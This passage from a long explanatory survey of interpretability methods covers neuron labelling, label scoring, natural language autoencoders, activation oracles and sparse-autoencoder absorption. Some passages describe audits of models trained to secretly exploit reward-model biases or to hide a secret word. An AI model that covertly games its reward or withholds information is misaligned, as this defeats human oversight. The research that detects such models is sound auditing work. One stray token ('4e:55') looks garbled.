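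The estimates also depend on how strong an activation must be to count. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that activates more weakly on stories about other voyages, and on steam engines and other technology of the period. Ignoring these weaker activations makes the neuron look more specific than it is. When he considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons in some small samples did not respond to arbitrary mixtures of inputs. That is a weaker requirement than responding to a single property, since a neuron that responds to two related properties would also meet it.

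Two estimates of how many neurons can be interpreted in GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of the model's 307,200 neurons. In 2023, he and his colleagues at OpenAI had managed to interpret only 1.7%. Sampling error would typically shift the new estimate by only about 2 percentage points, too little to explain the difference.

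| Figure | Model | What was counted | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | All neurons | A label written by GPT-4 predicts activations with a correlation above 0.7 |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job |

In 2023, a neuron with one clear meaning could still fail if GPT-4 described it badly, if GPT-4 couldn't turn a good description into accurate predictions, or if the description missed the weaker activations. In 2026, a neuron could pass even if its label predicted its values poorly. The rise from 1.7% to 70% therefore reflects both better tools and a different standard. The 90% figure also uses a different model and unit from the 70% figure. As thezvi notes, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

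A fairer comparison would apply both standards to the same neurons. Researchers could score the new labels by the 2023 method, or ask people who have not seen the new labels to judge whether the neurons that failed in 2023 have one main meaning.

### What the critics say

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. For example, in a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata recommends counting a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats those meanings as similar.

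The inputs that activate one neuron may have a single property in common, but sharing a neuron is not enough evidence of this. Otherwise, every polysemantic neuron would qualify by definition. Cammarata's observations of neurons during training could provide better evidence if they show that each new meaning developed from an old one. Researchers could also check whether later layers respond to the meanings in the same way. If later layers used extra computation to distinguish "iy" from "do it yourself", the two would not function as a single property in the network.

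Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were perfect. Hindustan Times illustrates it with a neuron for pointed objects, which might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. More modestly, suppose one neuron is 1 for pointed objects and another is 1 for socks, and a later neuron computes

max(0, pointed + socks − 1)

The later neuron is active only when both of the others are. The labels "pointed" and "socks" are correct, but neither describes what the combination does. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and important combinations may involve many more than two. HeadTopics reports Nanda's view that a full understanding requires explaining how neurons connect to form circuits.

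Two other critics appear in Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's internals. Hilton's figure does not directly contradict the 90%, because a neuron can have one main job that nobody has yet connected to anything the model does.

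Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He argues that understanding gets easier as it accumulates, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a jigsaw puzzle. He also expects larger models to have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. If he is right, this would help with circuits, but the percentages for single neurons cannot confirm it. thezvi calls the essay an important update but says it does not show that interpretability will soon be solved.

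### A description that fits everything

It is always possible to find a property that several examples share by making the description broader. A cat's face and a car front are both V-shaped, but they are also both pointed and symmetrical, and both have edges. Deciding whether an example fits the description also takes a lot of judgement. The Dobermann has a long, narrow muzzle and often pointed ears, so if it *had* activated the neuron, someone could easily have counted it as another V.

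Precision and recall help expose this problem. Suppose a neuron is active on 20 of 100 images, and three people propose labels for it. The table gives invented counts for each label and adds a third score, the average of the fraction of active images that fit the label and the fraction of inactive images that don't.

| Label | Images that fit | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
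| A cat | 10 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| A V shape | 24 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Something with an edge | 100 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Testing a label only on active images measures only its precision, and the broadest label scores highest because it fits everything, including all 20 active images. It is wrong on every inactive image, so including those in the test brings its average to 0.50, the same as guessing. The most useful inactive images are near misses such as the Dobermann, as long as someone decides whether they fit the label before seeing the neuron's response.

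Surprising descriptions can also pass such a test. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, a code that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr". Translating the Bengali suggested the same pattern. This description could be proved wrong, because it implies that the same kinds of words in Base64 should activate the neuron and other words in Base64 should not. If he had called it a neuron for "text in various forms", no input could have contradicted the description.

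### Scoring a label

People cannot run such tests by hand on hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, gave the work to GPT-4. This was the OpenAI project behind the 1.7%. GPT-4 first saw excerpts on which a neuron in GPT-2 XL was strongly active, along with the neuron's value on each token, and wrote a short label. A second run of GPT-4 saw only the label and some other excerpts, and predicted the neuron's value on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual values:

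r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the neuron's actual activation on token i, pᵢ is the predicted activation, and ā and p̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the neuron's activation, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relation to it.

Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron makes a good example, because some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". His tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Suppose the label is "mentions of the *Titanic*", and the excerpt begins "The Titanic lowered its last", with "boat" as the next word. Invented values might be:

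| | The | Titanic | lowered | its | last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Predicted value | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The actual values differ from their average by −3, 7, −3, −3 and 2, and the predictions differ from theirs by −2, 8, −2, −2 and −2. Multiplying these pairs and adding the results gives 6 + 56 + 6 + 6 − 4 = 70. The squared differences add up to 80 for each set, so the score is 70/√(80 × 80) = 0.875. The label gets a high score even though it misses one of the neuron's two triggers. If the neuron activated as strongly on "last" as on "Titanic", the score would fall to 0.61, below the 0.7 needed to count towards the 1.7%.

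The choice of excerpts affects the score as much as the formula does. The 1.7% comes from scoring labels on a mixture of random excerpts and ones that strongly activated the neuron. On random excerpts alone, about 0.2% of neurons passed. A neuron may barely activate on random text, so its score depends mainly on small variations in activation that the label does not describe. Including many strongly activating excerpts raises the score of a label that describes only the neuron's highest activations.

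Predicting a number for every token is also slow and compute-intensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed simpler tests. In detection, a language model uses a label to sort texts into those that should activate the feature and those that should not. The average in the table of image labels measures this kind of sorting. In fuzzing, the model sees texts with some words highlighted and judges whether those words activated the feature. Detection can confirm that a neuron responds to texts about ships without showing which word activated it, so fuzzing is useful because it can catch a label that identifies the right topic but the wrong word.

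Sorting can give a high score to a label that is much too broad if the inactive texts are random. Suppose a neuron responds only to the *Titanic* and its label is "ships". Hardly any random texts mention ships, so the label will sort nearly all of them correctly. Texts about other ships would expose the mistake. Paulo and colleagues also found that labels describe a feature's whole range better if the language model writes them from examples of different activation strengths instead of only the strongest.

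### Labels that fail on other texts

Even new examples give little protection against misreading a neuron if they come from the same source as the old ones. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, using four collections of text that included Wikipedia, books and Quora questions. In each collection, they found the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly. A neuron's top sentences in one collection often seemed to share a simple pattern, but its top sentences in another could share a completely different one. The same happened with directions that combined several neurons.

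Part of the explanation is that each collection contains only a narrow selection of possible sentences. Suppose a neuron's value is the sum of two quantities, one for music and one for dates. In a collection of song reviews without dates, only the music part varies, so the sentences that activate the neuron most are all about music. In a collection of historical records that never mention music, they are all about dates. A label based on one collection would pass a test on new sentences from that collection but wouldn't work on the other, so a researcher who had only one collection would have no reason to suspect that the label was incomplete.

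Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they choose which pictures to show animals. In Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Binxu Wang warns that calling a neuron a "cat neuron" because it responds to a cat can be a trap. Wang and Carlos Ponce use the responses of neurons in the visual system to guide an image generator, which can produce pictures no researcher would have thought to include. Feature visualisation had already done something similar for 4e:55, producing images of cats and cars. The method avoids the limits of a fixed set of pictures, but people still have to work out what the resulting images have in common.

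High scores can be misleading too. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They first checked whether each neuron was active on all the text its label described and on no other text. They then used interventions to check whether the neuron affected the model's output as the label implied. Even the labels GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no effect of the predicted kind.

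The errors show that the labels were often wrong about what activates the neurons, but the weak effects could occur even if the labels were perfect. A model may spread a concept over many neurons, so that changing one makes little difference. Gurnee and colleagues saw this with the French neuron in their larger model.

### What newer methods add

Later methods improve on GPT-4's labels. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to write labels and another to predict activations from them. They labelled every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and their labels were about as good as those written by human experts. They judged quality mainly by how well the labels predicted activations, the test that Bills and colleagues had introduced, so the result doesn't show how the neurons affect the output.

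*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) addressed that gap by labeling features using both the inputs that activate them and the tokens they make more likely. Labels based on outputs were better at predicting a feature's effects than labels based on inputs, and combining the two worked best overall. This would help with the *Titanic* neuron, since a label writer who knew that the neuron made "boat" more likely would not think those activations served an unrelated function.

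Some systems also run their own experiments. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham et al., 2024) describes one for image models. A language model proposes what a neuron detects, generates or edits images to test the proposal, and revises it based on the neuron's response. For example, it could remove the V shape from a picture of a cat and leave the fur. Its labels were comparable to those of human experts who could run the same experiments.

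*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Goodfire published on 10 November 2026 as the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, concludes that neurons are sparse, can be described concisely and behave predictably. It divides the computation behind each neuron into smaller circuits and groups these into modes. A neuron can have one mode, mostly one, or several. For example, one neuron responds to "Colorado" and has a rare second mode for "Tornado". Both words end in "ado", so the second mode might be an offshoot of the first, as "diy" was of "iy". Reporting the second mode separately is more informative than using a label broad enough to cover both.

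The paper evaluates its labels by detection and simulation, among other tests, so its claims are easier to check than the essay's estimates. It also compares neurons with random directions. This comparison matters because Bolukbasi and colleagues found convincing patterns in combinations of neurons too, and labels can score well even in untrained networks. If random directions got equally good labels, the scores would be weak evidence that neurons are the units the network uses.

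## Can a language model say what many activations or outputs share?

GPT-4 labelled neurons by reading texts that activated them. A language model can compare any two sets of texts in the same way, such as the answers of two chatbots. Researchers have also trained models to describe activations directly, but these descriptions are harder to check because people can't read activations.

### What one set of texts has more of

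Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, used two models to describe how two sets of texts differ. GPT-3 received five texts from each set and proposed a description of the difference, such as "is military-related". Five texts can have something in common by accident, so the researchers repeated this with different samples until they had 60 proposals. For each proposal, a second model judged which text fitted it better in 400 random pairs, each with one text from either set. The system kept the five proposals that best told the sets apart.

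The researchers tried this on 54 classification tasks that people had already described. A small version of GPT-3 on its own came close to the human description in 7% of them. Extra training and the second model's checks raised this to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 reached 76%. The system's description was sometimes better than the human one. Many researchers had used one dataset to study subjective writing, but the system described it as film reviews contrasted with plot summaries, which is how the dataset's creators had built it.

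Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added a held-out test. They split each set in half, let the system see only one half, and used the other to calculate the validity of each description d:

V(d) = (fraction of set A for which d is true) − (fraction of set B for which d is true)

In a made-up example, a researcher wants to know how chatbot A's answers differ from chatbot B's. A language model reads five answers from each and proposes three differences, which the researcher then checks on 200 new answers from each chatbot.

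| Proposal | First five, A and B | New answers, A | New answers, B | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends by offering more help | 4 and 1 | 124 | 32 | 0.62 − 0.16 = 0.46 |
| Mentions an animal | 3 and 0 | 6 | 7 | 0.030 − 0.035 = −0.005 |
| Is in English | 5 and 5 | 200 | 200 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The animals were a coincidence. The difference in offers of help is real, since the standard error of V is only about 0.04, but 38% of A's answers don't contain an offer. English is the only property that all of A's answers share, and it scores 0 because B's answers share it too. If B had answered in French, English would have scored 1. So the method finds properties that are more frequent in one set than in the other, and the choice of the other set determines which shared properties it can detect.

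Testing many proposals also produces false positives. If all 60 were worthless, about three would still pass a test at the usual 5% level, so the 2023 system drops any proposal with a p-value above 0.001. A true difference can be useless. If one set contains essays with high marks, "achieves higher scores" is true but doesn't describe how the essays are written. The researchers therefore gave the system a goal, such as finding differences in topic. This made it correct 12% more often on artificial sets that also differed in another way, such as language.

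GPT-3 could read only a few texts at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a method that uses the whole collection. It trains a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a whole text. It then selects the latents that best predict a target, such as a speaker's political party. A language model compares texts that strongly activate each selected latent with texts that don't activate it at all, and describes the difference. On artificial data with known differences, HypotheSAEs improved on earlier methods by at least 0.06 in F1. The selection step can use any statistical model, so a researcher can also control for other properties of the texts there, as *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) proposes. This is another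 way to separate language from topic in the French example.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports differences like the one in the invented table. Grok-4 made polite, open offers of further help 46.3 points more often than GPT-5, and GPT-OSS-120B used tables 38.1 points more often than a Qwen3 model. These results describe what the models write but don't show what happens inside them, where the same behavior could have many causes.

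### Turning an activation into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, have the same aim as a sparse autoencoder, but replace the list of latents with a written description. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z of it. The reconstructor, which sees only the description, produces an estimate of the activation, R(z). Training reduces the average of

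‖h − R(z)‖²

so the description has to carry information about the activation. But nothing in this loss requires the description to be true. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "Italian" for every French text and "French" for every Italian one, and the reconstructor learned to turn "Italian" into the activation of a French text. The loss would be exactly the same as with the correct words. The two models could also use a private code, such as "qx7" for French. The loss in contrast-consistent search had a similar weakness.

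The researchers therefore taught both models ordinary language first. Claude Opus 4.5 read text excerpts and summarised what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After this stage, the reconstructions explained about 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations, and training on the loss raised the figure to between 60 and 80%. A penalty discouraged the verbaliser from drifting too far from its starting point. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved, so a private code is a real danger. A drawback of the summaries is that they are another model's guesses about what matters in an activation.

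Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by changing the descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the meaning rather than the exact words or their order. But this test would not detect the swap of French and Italian, because a paraphrase of "Italian" still means Italian, so whether the descriptions are true has to be checked separately.

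The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the descriptions' claims about the input against the original text. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details. For example, a description of an activation from a text on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. False claims were common and did not become noticeably rarer as training continued. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

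### Checking claims about the model

Confirming a claim about what a model has inferred from its input takes evidence beyond the input itself, as an investigation of Claude Opus 4.6 shows. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. They almost never mentioned unrelated foreign languages, so it's unlikely that the verbaliser just tends to mention languages. The researchers then found support for the descriptions that didn't rely on the verbaliser: training examples with English prompts but responses still in the original language.

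Interventions provide another check. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers took the description of an activation from the prompt and changed "reward" to "penalty". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then gave odd answers more often than it did after they added a random direction. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" was a possible answer, so the effect can't be explained by the edit making those words more likely. The model's preference for even numbers was fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface. A similar edit, from a rabbit to a mouse, changed the rhyme in a poem only about half the time.

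It can still be unclear whether a description's content comes from the activations or from what the verbaliser already knew. In an audit, researchers studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model secretly exploited these biases. Some descriptions of its activations named the fictional Oxford study behind the documents, although the data used to train the verbaliser did not include those documents. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the same model, so it already had some knowledge of them.

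A verbaliser for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. If the words had come from the weights alone, both verbalisers should have used them, so the activations probably contributed something. A stronger test would give the verbaliser activations from a model that had never seen the documents. The descriptions were useful to an auditor either way, because they helped identify the cause of the model's behaviour.

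Each description covers only one activation. To find what many activations share, a researcher could compare their descriptions with descriptions of other activations, using the method for sets of texts. The comparison is essential because all the verbaliser's descriptions have the same format, short paragraphs with bold headings, which comes from Claude's summaries and has nothing to do with the activations.

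### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle answers specific questions instead of writing a general description. Anthropic described such oracles in 2025. The researchers insert activations from a target model into another language model, usually a copy of the target, and train it on three tasks:

- It answers questions about how the target model will behave under instructions that the oracle can't see, such as an instruction to act like a pirate.
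- It answers yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether it expresses a positive sentiment.
- It predicts the words that came before or after the token from which the activation was taken.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models that withhold information. One model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle received activations from this model and the question "What is the secret word?" Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such tests, but ordinary prompting worked better on the fourth.

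The oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, before the extra training that introduced the secrets, so they could not have memorised the secret word. Repeated success is good evidence that the word came from the activations.

Other questions lack this protection. In an example from Anthropic, a model's activations represent several clues about a user, but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle might combine the clues and correctly output "Irish", even though the model has no feature for being Irish. A probe can make this mistake too, but a linear probe can only add up what it reads, while an oracle is a complete language model.

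The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes of wording shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, confidently invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers had trained the oracles on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse. A verbaliser that writes freely can also invent things, but it has no question to suggest them.

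### Can the input alone explain the answers?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether earlier methods revealed anything that the input didn't. The questions were about facts such as the currency of the United States. One method, Latent Interpretation Tuning, trains a model to answer questions about activations, much like an oracle. Another, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a new prompt without special training. For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, but no activations. The scores are the fraction of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact.

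| Model | Latent Interpretation Tuning | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method did better on average than reading the text. An answer of "dollar" therefore doesn't show that the target model had retrieved the currency's name. If the activation identifies the United States, the answering model can supply that name itself.

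Li and colleagues confirmed that this was possible by training another model to rebuild the input text from Llama's activations. An ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the rebuilt text and the question also averaged 0.64. The activations contained information about the input, but the test could not show whether they contained anything the target model had added.

A better control uses two models trained on different facts. Suppose the target has learned that a fictional woman called Alice comes from Peru, while the describing model has learned that she comes from Norway. If the description of the target's activation includes "Norway", that word came from the describing model. In controlled tests of this kind, Li and colleagues found that descriptions often reflected what the describing model had learned, even when the target had not learned the fact in question. Using a copy of the target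 as the describer hides this error, because both models give the same answer.

The first objection still partly applies to the natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tasks they used to track how informative the descriptions were. The strongest evidence for their method comes from cases the input can't explain, such as the faulty training data.

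### What the training examples had in common

Sometimes the shared property comes from the data used to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of texts, such as documents containing false facts about baking cakes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, shows that researchers can often identify the subject of that collection from how fine-tuning changes the model's activations on unrelated texts.

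They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 unrelated texts and subtracted one model's activation from the other's at each of the first five tokens. They then averaged the differences across texts, separately for each position. Suppose the differences at one position for four texts are (1.3, 0.6), (0.7, −0.4), (1.1, −0.5) and (0.9, 0.3), which average to (1, 0). The second entries cancel out because some are positive and some are negative, so the average keeps only the shift in the first entry that all four texts share.

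The researchers used Patchscopes to turn this shift into a list of likely tokens, which included "Culinary" for the cake model. They also added the shift to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary prompts, and its answers began to resemble the fine-tuning data. An agent based on GPT-5 used these results, along with a limited number of prompts to both models, to try to work out what the fine-tuned model had learned. A second GPT-5 agent had the same task but could only chat with the models. The table gives the percentage of cases, across 33 fine-tuned models, in which each agent identified the broad subject and in which it also found much of the detail.

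| Information | Prompts allowed | Broad subject | Much of the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This comparison controls for guessing because both agents had the same general knowledge, so the gap between them must come from what they learned about the models. The agent with the activation differences did better even though it could send far fewer prompts.

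Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its prediction error by always favouring cake-related predictions instead of recognising when a text is about cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along the shared shift with its value from the original model. Predictions became worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. On unrelated text, predictions improved in two models, as expected from overfitting. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, they became slightly worse, but this also happened when the researchers replaced activations along other directions.

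The shared shift would therefore have low precision as a cake detector, because it is present on court rulings as well as recipes. It reveals a property shared by the training examples rather than by the current inputs.

The effect also depends on how narrow the training was. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened it considerably, and when there were as many unrelated texts as training examples, the agents no longer reliably identified even the broad subject. Broad training of the kind that produces chat assistants left little or no detectable trace. The method's high success rate is therefore specific to models whose final stage of training was unusually uniform.

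### Words without a second model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) avoids the problem of a describing model by not using one. It looks for the words that an activation tends to make the model itself produce, now or later. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The paper compares the functions of the workspace in the brain and in language models, but takes no position on whether language models have experiences.

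The researchers calculate how a small change in an activation h would alter the activations in the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average these rates of change over many positions and 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. Another matrix, W, is the one the model already uses to convert its last activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step, the scores for h are

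W J h

Each row of WJ is a direction for one token, so this "Jacobian lens" is a collection of linear readouts. Averaging removes effects that depend on the context. Suppose that raising the first entry of an activation by 1 raises the score for "French" by 2 in half of all contexts and has no effect in the rest. Raising the second entry by 1 changes the score by 3 in half of all contexts and by −3 in the rest. The averages are 1 and 0, so the direction for "French" is (1, 0).

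As a model read a list of animals, the lens's top words narrowed to the category the items shared. After "shark", the first item, the top words included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, they were mostly animal words.

About 25 of these directions were typically active at any one token in the middle layers, above the level expected from random directions. Together they accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Variation is an imperfect measure of information, as the enormous values in Qwen's activations showed, so the researchers also tested what this small part of the activations does.

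Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model's answer changed to rugby. Across many categories, such swaps put the new item among the five most likely answers in 88% of trials. The researchers had chosen the directions for their effect on words, so this result alone isn't very surprising.

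The researchers also obtained a direction for each concept without the lens, by recording the activation after "Tell me about" and the concept, then subtracting the average for other concepts. They split this direction into a part made of up to 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically contained only 6 to 7% of the variation, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder scaled to the same size. The remainder's small effect disappeared when the researchers stopped it from changing the lens directions in later layers.

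The model can still do some tasks using the rest of the activation, however. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions that required several unspoken steps fell sharply, and it fell almost to zero when the researchers removed the directions across more layers.

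In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unintelligible. It also misses properties that a model uses without naming them. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage that called for an adjective next and correctly continued with "unacceptable", but "adjective" was not among the lens's top words at any point in the passage. When the researchers asked the model which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared among them at three positions in the same passage.

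## How well do the features found match human definitions?

People who describe a feature after seeing the inputs that activate it can fit the description to those inputs. Researchers avoid this by defining a concept first, then measuring how much the inputs that meet the definition overlap with the inputs that activate the feature. The result depends heavily on how strictly they measure the overlap.

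### Overlap with labelled images

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared neurons in image classifiers with more than 1,000 concepts. It combined several image datasets in which most labels applied to individual pixels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's front leg counted as "cat", "leg" and "black".

In these classifiers, a neuron has a value at every position in the image, so its activity forms a map that researchers can lay over the labels. For each neuron, the researchers chose a threshold that its value exceeded at only 0.5% of all positions. If M is the set of positions above the threshold and L is the set of positions labelled with the concept, the score is the intersection over union:

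IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The score is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04.

Suppose the images have 1,000,000 positions in total. The neuron is active at 5,000 of them, because of how the researchers chose the threshold. If 10,000 positions are labelled "cat" and 600 of these are among the active ones, the score is

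600 / (5,000 + 10,000 − 600) ≈ 0.042

The neuron therefore counts as a cat detector, although 88% of its active region lies outside cats (a precision of 0.12) and it misses 94% of the area that cats cover (a recall of 0.06). By chance, only about 50 of the active positions would fall on cats, so the neuron's activity is related to cats, but "cat" is a poor description of what activates it.

The threshold is this low because a neuron that is active at 0.5% of positions cannot cover much of a common concept. If the concept fills 10% of all positions, even a neuron that is never active outside it scores at most 0.05. A higher threshold would exclude every detector for common concepts, but the low one also admits neurons that are only loosely related to rare concepts. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

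When a neuron passes the threshold for several concepts, the method keeps only the one with the highest score. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars might therefore appear in the results as a cat detector. If Cammarata is right that such a neuron detects V shapes, the method could find this only in images where someone had labelled V shapes.

Human raters also judged the labels. They saw 15 images for each neuron, with the most active patches highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. Among neurons in the last convolutional layer that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. As with the Golden Gate latent, these ratings do not measure recall.

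A further experiment is more convincing because it doesn't depend on any single match being close. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of that layer, replacing each of its 256 neurons with a mixture of all of them. The classifier would work exactly as well if the next layer undid the rotation, but the number of different concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. If the low threshold alone had produced the matches, the mixtures should have matched about as many concepts as the neurons did. Single neurons in this network therefore match human concepts more often than random mixtures do, even if many of the matches are loose.

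### A concept with an exact definition

Everyone agrees on what the first letter of a word is and where the pieces stand on a chessboard, so if a feature doesn't match these labels, the mismatch has to come from the feature or the model. With a label like "cat's leg", the mismatch could also come from people disagreeing about where the leg ends.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested how well sparse autoencoder latents match the concept of a word's first letter. They used the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open Google model for which Google DeepMind had published a large set of sparse autoencoders. They gave the model prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", trained a logistic probe for each letter, and took the latent closest in direction to each probe. In no autoencoder did these latents match the probes' average F1, which combines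 precision and recall. The latents tended to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders with few active latents per token, and the reverse in those with many.

Chanin and colleagues found a latent that reached an F1 of 0.81 for "starts with S". In their example prompt, it was active on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". A second latent, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, was active instead. They call this feature absorption and attribute it to training that rewards using few latents.

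To see how it works, suppose the first entry of an activation stands for "starts with S" and the second for "short". The activation is then (1, 0) for "sand" and (1, 1) for "short". Two dictionaries can reconstruct both words perfectly:

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the S latent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of the "short" latent | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
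| Strengths on "sand" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Sum of strengths on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the direction for "short" already includes "starts with S", so the S latent can stay off for that word. The encoder can do this with the weights (1, −1), which give the S latent a score of 1 on "sand" and 0 on "short". For "short", the L1 penalty then falls from 2 to 1.41, and the number of active latents falls from two to one.

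The combined latents for French sport and French law reduced activation strength in the same way, but a dictionary needed a separate latent for every combination. Absorption needs no extra latents, because "short" already has its own and only that latent's direction changes. A larger dictionary has more latents for specific words and so more opportunities for absorption. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries, and also in those with fewer active latents.

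The researchers also produced absorption on purpose. In artificial data with four known features, a sparse autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. The researchers then made the second feature occur only with the first, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". After this change, the first latent stayed off whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction contained both features. They also proved that this lowers the training loss.

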